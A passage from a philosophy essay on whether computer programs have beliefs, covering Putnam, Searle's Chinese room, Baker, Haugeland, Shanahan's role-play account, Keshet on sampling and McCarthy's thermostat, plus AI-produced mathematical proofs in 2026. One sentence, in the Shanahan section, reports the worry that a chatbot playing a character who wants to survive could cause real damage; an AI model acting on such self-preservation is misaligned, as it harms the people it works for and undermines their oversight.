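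Calling a program's beliefs borrowed can also mean that its authors gave its states their meaning. People can give a thing meaning without having made it. If two friends re-enact a naval battle on a beach and let a pebble stand for the flagship, the pebble gets that meaning from them.

Calling a program's beliefs borrowed can also mean that its authors deserve the credit or the blame. Boden described a graphics program by Karl Sims that makes nineteen random changes to a rule for drawing a picture, displays the results, and lets a visitor choose one or two to "breed" from. After many rounds, the screen may show a picture that nobody could have imagined. Sims wrote the program, but a visitor with a good eye might also deserve credit, and some of the result was luck. Credit can be divided this way even when the picture is an abstract pattern that isn't about anything.

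In the numbered argument, only the statement that people wrote or chose the program's instructions, data and goals is about causes. The steps from that statement to the conclusion that a program's states have only derived aboutness are about meaning, and so is the requirement that a thinker's own beliefs have original aboutness. Credit is not part of the argument, although it often comes up in the same discussions. Harvey (2024) argues that AI tools have had no agency or motivations of their own, so the blame for any "robots taking over" may fall exclusively on human users. Even if Harvey is right about the blame, that would not show where the meaning of the tools' states comes from, and those users may not have written any of the program.

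The conclusion follows without the statement about causes. That statement serves to make it seem more plausible that a program wants nothing for its own sake, since its goals are only what somebody typed in. This is weak support, because children get many of their goals from parents and teachers, and those goals really do become their own.

Some sceptics' arguments against computer agency do not depend on computers having human authors. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes the common intuition that a Mars rover's actions only extend the agency of the roboticists, because its design ties it to their intentions. But the paper's main subject is the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that computers cannot act because they lack a first-person perspective, which includes being able to think of one's thoughts as one's own. Baker thought that no process of following rules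 could produce such a perspective. In later work she denied that things people make for a purpose are deficient for that reason.

### Putnam on phonograph records and reprogramming

Eighteen years before he reviewed Boden, Putnam considered two popular arguments that depend heavily on the program's author. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagines a robot called Oscar that has different parts from human beings but obeys the same psychological laws, and asks whether Oscar is conscious. He uses "conscious" to cover thoughts, attitudes and character as well as feelings.

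One argument compares a robot to a phonograph record, which plays music but does not make any. A robot likewise only plays back behaviour, so if the robot Oscar tells a joke and people laugh, they are really appreciating the programmer's wit.

Putnam replied that this ignores robots that learn. He agreed that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were just a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. But Oscar might start out as helpless as a newborn baby, grow up among people, pick up their culture and one day invent a joke. The programmer would have invented "a system which could one day produce new jokes", not the joke itself. Someone who knew all the laws of Oscar's psychology might be no better than anyone else at predicting what Oscar would say at dinner, just as a psychologist who knew the laws of human psychology might still be surprised by her friends.

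The wit in an unplanned joke doesn't always belong to the machine. Irwin (1995), in *Creative computing*, reports a story by a program called Tale-Spin. Henry Ant is thirsty and walks to the river bank, where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting. Henry slips, falls in, can't call for help, and drowns. The story ends with Bill apparently still sitting on the bank. The programmer had forgotten to tell the program something everyone knows about how people behave. Readers may well laugh, but not at the programmer's wit, and it would be generous to credit the program with any. Putnam's reply works for Oscar because Oscar is assumed to have a complete human psychology, and Tale-Spin had nothing like that.

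The other argument is that a robot has no real character of its own, because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way. On this view, a human being who was reprogrammed through brain surgery would no longer be fully human but a kind of monster. Putnam replied that if surgeons turned a criminal into a good citizen but left him able to learn and develop, and perhaps even to become a criminal again, he would not be a monster. If Oscar's psychology really is like a human being's, then surgeons or programmers can change Oscar only as far as they could change a person.

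The philosopher Kurt Baier had made a related point about pleasure and pain. He argued that if a robot acts pleased whenever a certain part of it jangles, a programmer could make it act hurt at the same jangling instead, whereas a real pain is painful by nature. Putnam replied that this depends on which physical state one has in mind. If it is a peripheral state, like a signal from the skin, surgeons could in principle reconnect it in a human being too. If it is a complicated state of the whole brain, it may be impossible to reconnect in a human or a robot.

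Putnam then argued that all such arguments share a defect. They depend on two claims about robots, that people made them and that the makers chose their behaviour in advance. But we might discover that superintelligent creators built us too and anticipated everything we would ever say, and we would not conclude that we had never had a thought. The second claim is also not true of every possible robot, since some could learn.

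Putnam's replies seriously weaken the idea that a thinker's beliefs are someone else's just because the thinker has an author. They also undermine Samuel's reply to Wiener, which relied on a contrast between people and things that act only on what someone has put into them. Putnam didn't claim to have shown that Oscar is conscious, and said that arguments on Oscar's side were "just about nonexistent".

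A defender of the borrowing view can still fairly respond that many actual programs are much more like the phonograph record than like Oscar, and that Putnam's replies do not apply to them. PARRY, for example, did not develop its beliefs through experience with psychiatrists.

The other response uses Boden's argument. If we discovered our creators, we would still get hungry and toothache would still hurt, so an explanation of why we eat or go to the dentist would end with our own hunger and pain, whatever our creators wanted us for. Boden's test therefore gives the right answer about artificial people, where the phonograph argument gives the wrong one. But the defender must then explain what hunger has that a stored goal lacks. Boden's own answers were feeling and biological need, and neither has much to do with who wrote the program.

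### The proofs of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released proofs and other results on hundreds of mathematical problems, all by an AI model. They are a much better test of "nothing comes out which has not been put in" than Samuel and Wiener had. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture is about long lists of equations of the form

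$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$$

Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, counted as on a clock with *p* hours. Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. The conjecture states that, if *p* is large enough, it is still NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1 per cent of them. (Roughly, a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.)

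Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post from the day after the release, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes the text messages she sent while first reading the proof. It felt to her like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", and it used earlier results without explaining how they could help, given known impossibility results. But the release included a version that Lean, a proof-checking program, had verified. Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying the argument with Khot and other colleagues. In a talk abstract that Aaronson posted at the end of October, she described the innovation as "a new code construction", which she called "Hadamard with a noise test". In this field, a code writes information out at length so that a checker can detect errors by reading only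 a few symbols.

People had put a great deal into the model. Its training text contained a lot of human mathematics, the conjecture was Khot's, and the Hadamard code was already known. But the construction that made the proof work was new to the leading experts on the subject. If "put in" means that some author wrote, chose or knew the thing, then Samuel's slogan is false.

In another case, what people had put in was misleading. Quanta Magazine reported that AI had discovered a mathematical object, despite the claim in an influential 1996 paper that no such object could exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

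The slogan applies to people as much as to machines if we defend it by saying that the theorem was already implicit in the axioms of mathematics and the model only drew it out. By that standard, every theorem a human has proved was also implicit in the axioms, and Euclid got out only what he had put in.

Samuel's claim about intentions holds up somewhat better. The model was working on Khot's conjecture because people at OpenAI wanted to see whether it could solve such problems. Its search for a new code can count as a subsidiary aim in Samuel's sense, since it served a goal that came from people. The proofs show that a machine can find something its authors did not know while working on a task they chose.

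They also make it harder to give the authors all the credit. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed 80 years before. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called this the one interesting result so far that AI had "produced autonomously", and The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* described it as a contribution for which "explicit credit must be given to AI". But crediting something does not always mean thinking it has beliefs, since a farmer can credit a new fertiliser with a good harvest.

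None of this refutes the claim that a program's states get their meaning from people, because a result can be entirely new and still have only derived aboutness. A computer could print every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and run each one through Lean until one passed as a proof of Khot's conjecture. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but it would eventually succeed. The proof might contain a construction no one had ever thought of. It would be about equations and unknowns because mathematicians had settled what the symbols stand for, and it would be strange to say that the computer believed any of it.

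OpenAI's model can't have worked like that, because it would never have finished. Something in it must respond to whatever makes one line of argument more promising than another. That might be the start of a case for original aboutness, but the evidence would have to come from what goes on inside the model, since the proof would read the same whether or not the model had it.

The new results create a problem for the word "borrowed", because one can only borrow a belief from somebody who has it. Before October 2026, apparently nobody believed that a Hadamard code with a noise test would prove the conjecture, and on the day after the release Aaronson thought that people had understood almost none of the proofs. If the model believed that the construction worked, it did not get that belief from people. A defender can still say that the model borrowed the language of mathematics from them. The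 text was already meaningful, as an English sentence can be the first time anyone writes it, and its meaning could have come from the language that mathematicians share, though not from what any of them thought about the new construction.

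## The case that the attributions are only figures of speech

Some philosophers think that a computer program has no beliefs, whether its own or its makers', and that "the program thinks so" is a figure of speech like "the lawn is thirsty". A printed proof can be about equations, but nobody thinks that the paper believes the theorem, and these philosophers see the computer that produced the proof in much the same way.

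On the figurative view, POLITICS believed nothing, while someone who holds the borrowing view can say that it believed, at second hand, that the Soviet Union would try to control the canal.

### The Chinese room

The most famous argument for the figurative view is Searle's, which he aimed at programs closely related to POLITICS. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, including Abelson, had worked on programs that used scripts to answer questions about simple stories. Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, though the story never mentions it, and Schank's programs could give answers of this sort. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a position Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection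 to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for testing ideas about the mind.

He then imagined doing the computer's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the instructions "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that there is a hamburger in the story. When they give him stories in English, his answers are equally good, but he understands every word.

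The argument can be set out like this:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shapes.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow any such rules for Chinese and still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer that follows the rules has nothing relevant that this person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.
5. The same is true of every other state that is about something, including belief.

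Searle's short version is that a program has syntax (rules about the form of symbols) but no semantics (nothing that the symbols mean).

This case does not depend on programs having authors. Searle thought that people are thinking machines, and that a man-made machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a machine could think just by running the right program.

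### The systems reply and the robot reply

When Searle presented the argument at Berkeley, some people objected to the claim that the computer has nothing relevant that the man lacks. Their "systems reply" was that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

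John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, compared the man in Searle's Chinese room to Mr. Hyde in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Hyde carries out in his head a process called Dr. Jekyll, which conducts a written conversation in Chinese. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll would if certain other conditions for understanding were met.

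Searle's answer has a gap, as McCarthy's comparison shows. A whole can lack something that one of its parts has, just as a novel in English can contain a letter in Chinese. So even if the system is only part of the man, his ignorance doesn't prove that the system understands nothing.

Searle also argued that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thought the only reason for crediting the second part with understanding was that it had the right inputs and outputs and a program in between. A stomach can be described that way too, and nobody thinks it understands anything. These are good points against the view that passing for a Chinese speaker proves understanding. But Searle set out to prove that the system does *not* understand, and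 the lack of a good reason to think it does doesn't prove that.

John Haugeland also doubted that computers understand anything, but he was unimpressed by Searle's Chinese room argument. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he agreed that Searle would not understand Chinese but called this "quite beside the point", since Searle plays the part of the processor and nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand it.

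People who make the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, accept that shuffling symbols is not enough. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and movable arms, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that the right program is enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols mean no more to him than before.

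I think Searle's answer to the robot reply is weaker than his answer to the systems reply. The robot reply is about how the symbols are connected to the world, and that connection exists whether or not the man knows about it. Dretske's bacterium doesn't know that its magnet points towards safe water either. If Dretske was right that the magnet represents the direction anyway, the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot's states are about nothing.

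The Chinese room also tests for understanding of language, which is more demanding than belief. A dog would do badly in the room whether the questions were in Chinese or English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a fancy robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any language.

### Doors, thermostats and calculators

Searle's explanation for why people talk about machines as if they had minds is that our tools extend our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them in terms of those purposes. We say that an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", but nobody thinks the door literally knows anything. It opens when somebody wants to come in, and only the people involved want or know anything.

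McCarthy wrote that even a thermostat could be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory which denies this is false. He said he was asserting this without argument, but he asked readers to think hard for a minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant.

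The thermostat clearly fails this test, but it is less clear that every program does. PARRY had variables for emotions that affected which beliefs it acted on, and a language model can report a guess hesitantly and drop it if someone objects. Searle would call this as-if hesitation, but he would need the Chinese room argument to support that, because the list of features no longer rules such programs out.

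Searle's account of weak AI treats even a computer's calculation as only as-if calculation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Larry Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* challenges this with a calculator called Cal. Most people would say that Cal doesn't think, yet we all talk as though it really adds and subtracts. If calculating is a mental ability and Cal has it, then at least one mental word is literally true of a machine. Searle can say that Cal doesn't really calculate, but that is a surprising claim to make about a calculator.

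In 1980 John Searle had allowed that computers have syntax. By the time of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he thought they don't have even that, except in relation to somebody who interprets them. Physics describes voltages, not symbols, and a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as one. He suggested that the molecules in the wall behind him were moving in some pattern that matched the structure of WordStar, a word processor, so in this sense the wall was running WordStar.

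The obvious objection to the claim that a wall could count as running WordStar is that you can't use the wall to type a letter. A computer running WordStar would have responded differently, in a predictable way, if you had pressed a different key, whether or not anyone was interpreting it. This doesn't show that the machine's states mean anything, but it does make it hard to believe that a program's structure depends entirely on how an observer interprets the machine.

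If the Chinese room argument works, no computer literally believes anything just because of the program it runs. The argument leaves open whether a computer could believe something because of how it is connected to the world.

### Baker on the word "I"

In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) argued for the narrower conclusion that computers can't act, because they lack a first-person perspective. On her account, an agent must be able to form intentions, which involve thinking of oneself as "I".

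She explained the first-person perspective with a story about J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire. After kidnappers hit him on the head, he loses his memory and scrapes a living on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can have either belief without the other, thinking about yourself as "I" is different from thinking about someone who happens to be you.

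Baker thought no such difference exists for a computer. If a computer called Q prints "I am in state S", this amounts to "Q is in state S", and "I" is just another name. She imagined Q wired so badly that whenever it used "I", it gave answers that were true of another computer, R. A person can't make that mistake, because someone who takes a mild heart attack for heartburn still can't be wrong about whose chest hurts.

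Yet it seems easy to build a machine that is in Johnson's position. Suppose that warehouse robot number 7 goes to recharge when its internal gauge is low, and that it also keeps a list of the other robots it sees and the battery levels on their displays. The gauge sticks at full. The robot passes a mirror and adds to its list that robot 7 is nearly flat, but it carries on working, because only the gauge can send it to the charger. It has one way of keeping track of robot 7 and another of keeping track of itself, and they have come apart. (The case of Q isn't decisive either. A small child who mixes up "I" and "you" has a problem with words, and may know perfectly well who is hungry.)

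Baker could reply that the robot doesn't conceive of either record as its own. She thinks self-consciousness involves this kind of conception, and the robot may lack it. But then something other than the Johnson story would have to show that machines lack a first-person perspective.

Her argument is also compatible with computers having many beliefs. She granted, for the sake of discussion, that computers have "thoughts" in a very weak sense, meaning internal states with content such as "2 + 2 = 4". If she is right, PARRY did not intend to mislead its interviewer, and it did not even assert anything, since asserting is something one does intentionally. But POLITICS could still have believed, in the weak sense, that the treaty would give the canal to Panama.

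### Only living things

Other philosophers object that a robot isn't alive. Paul Ziff argued in *The Feelings of Robots* that only living creatures can literally have feelings. In his view, robots may take things but not borrow them, and may voice apologies but not make any. He meant this as a point about language. "The robot feels tired" is a kind of contradiction, because "feels tired" applies only to living things.

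This is rather weak as an argument about language. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations for a living, and we now use it literally for machines. If our words for feelings and beliefs don't currently apply to robots, we could extend them, and we would still want to know whether robots were like us in the ways that matter.

In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), Douglas Long tries to explain why life would matter to having a mind. He starts from Wittgenstein's remark that we can't imagine a stone in pain, but that when we look at a wriggling fly, the idea of pain gets a foothold. Long asks us to replace the fly with a battery-powered beetle that crawls realistically across the table. Once we know it's a machine, the foothold disappears, although the movements are the same. He thinks a fly's movements mean something to us because we know that flies need food and try to avoid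 capture, whereas the only interests behind a robot's movements are its makers'.

This resembles Boden's point about needs, but Long concludes from it that psychological words are not literally true of robots at all. He would still accept that an artificial human being had a mind if scientists assembled it from synthetic cells and it grew and developed as people do.

William Lycan describes the hardest case for this view. A virus attacks the nervous system of a woman called Henrietta, and surgeons replace her neurons, a few at a time, with tiny devices that do the same job, until no living tissue is left. Her personality, her poetry and her reports of what she sees stay the same throughout. If she had beliefs at the start and has none at the end, she must have lost them along the way, and it is hard to see which operation could have caused the loss.

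Long replies that Henrietta may count as a living thing while she still has living organs, so his view allows her to keep her mind. But once all her parts are inorganic, she has, in his view, been replaced by an android that voices "outdated information" about what Henrietta used to want. The android has no real interest in food, relatives or friends.

Long may be right about food, but his view is much harder to accept about friends. If the android phones Henrietta's oldest friend every Sunday and is upset when she doesn't answer, we would explain this by saying that it wants to talk to her and believes she is usually at home. Long says these explanations have stopped being true, but only the material has changed, and he had set out to explain why that mattered. His case is also much stronger for pain and fear than for belief. Lycan observed that some philosophers who hesitate to credit a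 perfect android with feelings will readily credit it with beliefs, and nothing Long says about hunger and mating explains why they are wrong.

### Haugeland on giving a damn

Haugeland thought that computers fail to understand language because, in his phrase, they don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reproduces the story he used to illustrate this, about a friend whose white rat followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, which ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, to applause from passers-by.

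German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing, and that only someone with a sense of self that can be awkwardly compromised could see that.

This has failed as a prediction about translation. Current language models translate the rat story without difficulty. They can also translate "the box was in the pen", the sentence about a playpen that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used in 1960 to show how much translation depends on common sense. These models may have a sense of self that embarrassment can threaten, but it seems much more likely that a program can translate "sheepish" correctly without one.

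But Haugeland had a deeper argument, which doesn't depend on what computers can do. In his interview with Pagondiotis, he said that nothing could be about anything unless there were a difference between getting things right and getting them wrong. In science, this difference exists because scientists put their theories at risk by running experiments whose results might conflict with them. Scientists work hard to resolve these conflicts, and sometimes they have to face giving up the whole theory. Someone who didn't care about the conflicts could not be a scientist. Haugeland concluded that the kind of original aboutness distinctive of human beings depends on people taking responsibility for what they think, and he was "quite confident" that computational machines can't take such responsibility.

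*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies Haugeland's argument to language models and contrasts "additive" with "transformative" views of understanding. On an additive view, a model that translates well has most of the understanding a human translator has, and caring would be an addition to it. On a transformative view, caring fundamentally changes what understanding is, so a model's success with the rat story does not show a partial form of human understanding. The transformative view protects Haugeland's argument from the translation example, but it also means that no performance by a machine could count against the argument.

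I give more weight to an objection about animals and indifferent people. A dog can wrongly believe that its bowl is full without being prepared to give up a theory. Someone can also believe that a roundabout has four exits and not care at all. Haugeland could reply that this person cares about being right in general, and he limited his strongest claim to the kind of aboutness that seems distinctive of people. But if dogs have a humbler kind of belief, a program might too. Engineers might also be able to build a machine that does care. Epoché Magazine (2023) suggests drawing on Haugeland and Heidegger to make models more responsive to time and to their own limits, and says that with enough time "we might make computers give a damn".

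### A loop called UNDERSTAND

McDermott (1976), a computer scientist, gave a warning that is more modest than these arguments and harder to dispute. His paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* criticised habits of his own field, including one he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he described a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that this researcher is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

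If we rename the terms in the ideology machine and make the same substitutions in what the user types, the program works exactly as before. "Cuba" could become C17, "subverts Latin America" P4, "liberals" K3, and the denial routine R9. Given certain pairs, R9 then constructs the opposite pair, goes through the members of K3, and succeeds if at least half of them pass a test.

With its names replaced, the program could be about almost anything. A football supporter could read C17 as a rival club and P4 as "bribes referees", and find it a decent model of how fans reason. The program was about the Cold War mainly because of the original names, and we could tell from them what Abelson and Carroll had in mind.

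Even after the renaming, though, the program really does have a regular way of getting rid of unwelcome claims. The lack of an English label also doesn't show that G0034 doesn't understand, since nerve cells have no English labels either, and some large collections of them understand English. McDermott asked for evidence that didn't depend on the name, so his warning is about careless descriptions and doesn't show that they are false.

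The individual numbers inside a language model come from training, so nobody names them. People add the interpretation later, when they describe what the model does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" encourages readers to think of ChatGPT as a speaker who means something, before anyone has asked whether it means anything.

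### Shanahan on models that play a part

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave the best-known version of this caution for language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He pointed out that a model may complete "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", but that knowing which word is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He thought it was fine to say in casual conversation that a model "knows" such things, as long as we remember how it differs from a person who can look at a map and correct a mistake.

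This doesn't help much when a chatbot says "I think" or "I'm sorry", as chatbots often do. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we treat the chatbot as playing a character. The model has learned how different sorts of people talk, and it uses the conversation so far to pick which sort to imitate. We can use ordinary words like "believes" about the character without applying them literally to the model.

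"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If you ask it to reveal the object, and then regenerate the answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The paper suggests that the model is better described as maintaining a range of possible characters than as committed to one.

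They also used role play to classify false statements. Suppose a model trained on text from 2021 says that France are the football world champions, although Argentina have since won. The model is playing a helpful, well-informed person speaking in 2021, so it isn't lying. They thought role play could still be harmful, because a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do as much damage as a person who really wants to.

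That last point creates a difficulty for the account. An actor who plays a poisoner has beliefs of his own, including the belief that he hasn't poisoned anybody. Shanahan and his colleagues did not think that the model had an authentic voice behind its characters, so nobody is pretending, and "role play" is itself a figure of speech. If the same character turns up in nearly every conversation, sends real emails and fixes real software, it gets harder to say how playing someone who believes that a file is missing differs from believing it. The twenty questions example has also dated a little, because many models now write out reasoning before they answer. A model that writes down "teapot" and can still read its note later has a chosen object to stick to.

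In a December 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan said that people had more than once taken his earlier paper to be reductionist, and that he did not endorse such positions. By his own account, he was concerned with how we use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and with how belief talk can mislead us. He was not trying to prove such talk false or to say what models ultimately are. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* he asked whether it could ever make sense to call the characters that models play conscious, even though one can describe what they do as "merely" role play, and he didn't treat that description as settling the matter.

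### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models can't be morally responsible for anything, because responsibility requires an agent that has original aboutness and can take its actions as its own. An agent has original aboutness if its thoughts are about things without anyone having to interpret them that way. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. Keshet likens language models instead to a thermometer, which is faulty, not mistaken, when it shows the wrong temperature, and whose reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

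This makes the aboutness of a model's output derived, which is partly the borrowing view again. But Keshet also denies that the model means what it prints, and the title gives one of the reasons. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score $z_i$. It converts these scores into probabilities, and then usually picks a token at random according to the probabilities:

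$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, *T*, controls how likely a model is to pick lower-scoring tokens. Keshet argues that picking at random isn't choosing. When a model gives different answers to the same question, it has not weighed the alternatives and committed to one.

That seems right, but it tells us little about belief. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the only candidates are "Paris", with a score of 10, and "Lyon", with a score of 4. At a temperature of 1, the model will pick "Paris" about 99.8 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2, it will still do so about 95 per cent of the time. Developers can also remove the randomness and always take the highest score. If anything in the model amounts to a belief about France, it will be in whatever made the score for "Paris" so much higher before any random choice was made.

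Keshet also argues that training teaches a model only to predict the next token in human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage. But developers usually train assistants further by having the model generate answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This further training may not give a model commitments, but one can't rule them out by describing the first stage alone.

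Another reason is that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and defend breaking them in another. Barristers and school debaters also argue both sides, so a single speech doesn't show what a speaker believes. It would take many conversations to find out whether a model had a settled view.

Keshet also considers functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief because of the causal role it plays. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful *for the system*. But most functionalists care about what happens between the inputs and the outputs, so they don't have to say that a giant list of prepared answers has beliefs. Answering them would require looking at what the states inside a model do.

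*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also from 2026, is more careful. It introduces the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that fluent language gives us even when we know we are talking to a machine. More fluent language could strengthen this impression without making it more accurate. The review says that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be accurate, but that the strength of the impression is poor evidence for them.

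Attributing beliefs to a language model is like seeing a face in a cloud, but only up to a point. You can look at the cloud again and confirm that it is only water. People who examine a language model find billions of numbers, and they disagree about whether such numbers could add up to a belief.

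## The case that programs literally have beliefs

John McCarthy, who had spent years trying to get computers to reason, thought that a machine could literally have beliefs, and he argued for this using a machine as simple as a thermostat. In his view, people who build and repair machines need words like "believes" to describe them, for much the same reasons that we all need such words to describe one another.

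In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) set two standards for saying that a machine believes something. The statement is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A legitimate statement may still have little use. It is useful if it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

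He also wanted to attribute mental qualities one at a time. A machine might have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs or a sense of humour. So he refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities at all".

### A thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the temperature on the dial and off when it is a degree above. He credited the thermostat with one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs.

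| Room temperature | What the thermostat believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | The room is too cold. | Turns the heat on |
| Within a degree of the setting | The room is OK. | Leaves the heat as it is |
| A degree or more above the setting | The room is too hot. | Turns the heat off |

The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the Battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs. McCarthy didn't think it understood the concept of "too cold" either, since the phrase is part of our language and not the thermostat's.

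He admitted that the example was partly a provocation, and that we can understand a thermostat without talking about its beliefs. But he found such talk natural when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold up there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. We make the same distinction between a mistaken belief and a failed action when we ask whether someone didn't know the gas was on or knew but couldn't turn it off.

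Describing machines as having beliefs becomes more useful as they get more complicated. McCarthy gave the example of time-sharing systems, which let many people use one large computer at once. If the system won't run a user's program, it may believe that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, or that he has used up his quota. Engineers could often check these possibilities without knowing much about how the system worked inside, which was useful because the people who repaired such systems often hadn't written them.

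### Why McCarthy judged whole sets of beliefs

For machines in general, McCarthy wrote $B(s,p)$ to mean "when the machine is in state $s$, it believes the sentence $p$". $B$ is in effect a complete list of what the machine believes in each state. We choose the language of the sentences for our convenience, and the machine doesn't have to contain any of them.

McCarthy did not think that anyone could define belief by a general rule that looked at a machine and its surroundings and settled each belief separately. He proposed tests for a whole list instead. A good list is one that agrees with our ideas of what such a machine would believe, and the beliefs on it can be false. He preferred a list to the extent that:

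- it includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs on it;
- the beliefs change in a reasonable way, as a result of observation, messages or inference, and not too quickly;
- the beliefs are mostly consistent;
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals;
- the machine's assertions are among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying;
- it includes beliefs about the machine itself where we need them, such as a belief that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston;
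- it contains no more beliefs than it needs to account for what the machine does.

The last test rules out crediting stones with beliefs, because stones don't do anything that beliefs would help explain. It also rules out adding beliefs about the Battle of Waterloo to the ones we credit to a thermostat.

We can't test whether something has a particular belief without assuming something about its goal. Suppose a room is at 15 degrees and the thermostat turns on the heat. We could say the thermostat believes the room is at 15 degrees and wants it at 20, or that it believes the room is at 25 and wants it at 30. Either pair makes sense of what it did. But if it believed the room was at 25 and wanted it at 20, turning on the heat would make no sense. We prefer the first pair because we expect a working sensor to produce roughly true beliefs about the room.

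More than one list might do well on these tests. In that case, McCarthy would say that a machine believes something only if all the reasonably good lists agree:

$$M \text{ believes } p \text{ in state } s \iff B(s,p) \text{ for every reasonably good } B$$

He didn't expect them to disagree much. Someone who solves a cryptogram has to guess the cipher and the message together, and can rarely prove the solution is unique. But a cryptogram almost never has two solutions that work unless it is very short.

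A thermostat does so little that more than one set of beliefs can fit its behavior, just as a very short cryptogram can have more than one solution. McCarthy mentioned a second way of describing its beliefs, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he couldn't say which description was better. A program that has conversations and carries out plans gives us much more evidence for choosing between descriptions.

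### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett came to a similar view by thinking about how to play chess against a computer. In 1971, he described three ways of predicting the computer's next move.

From the physical stance, you predict what the machine will do using the laws of nature. You could in principle follow the effects of your keystrokes through the circuits until the machine printed a move, but this would take an absurd amount of work. We mostly use the physical stance when something has broken down, for example to predict that the computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

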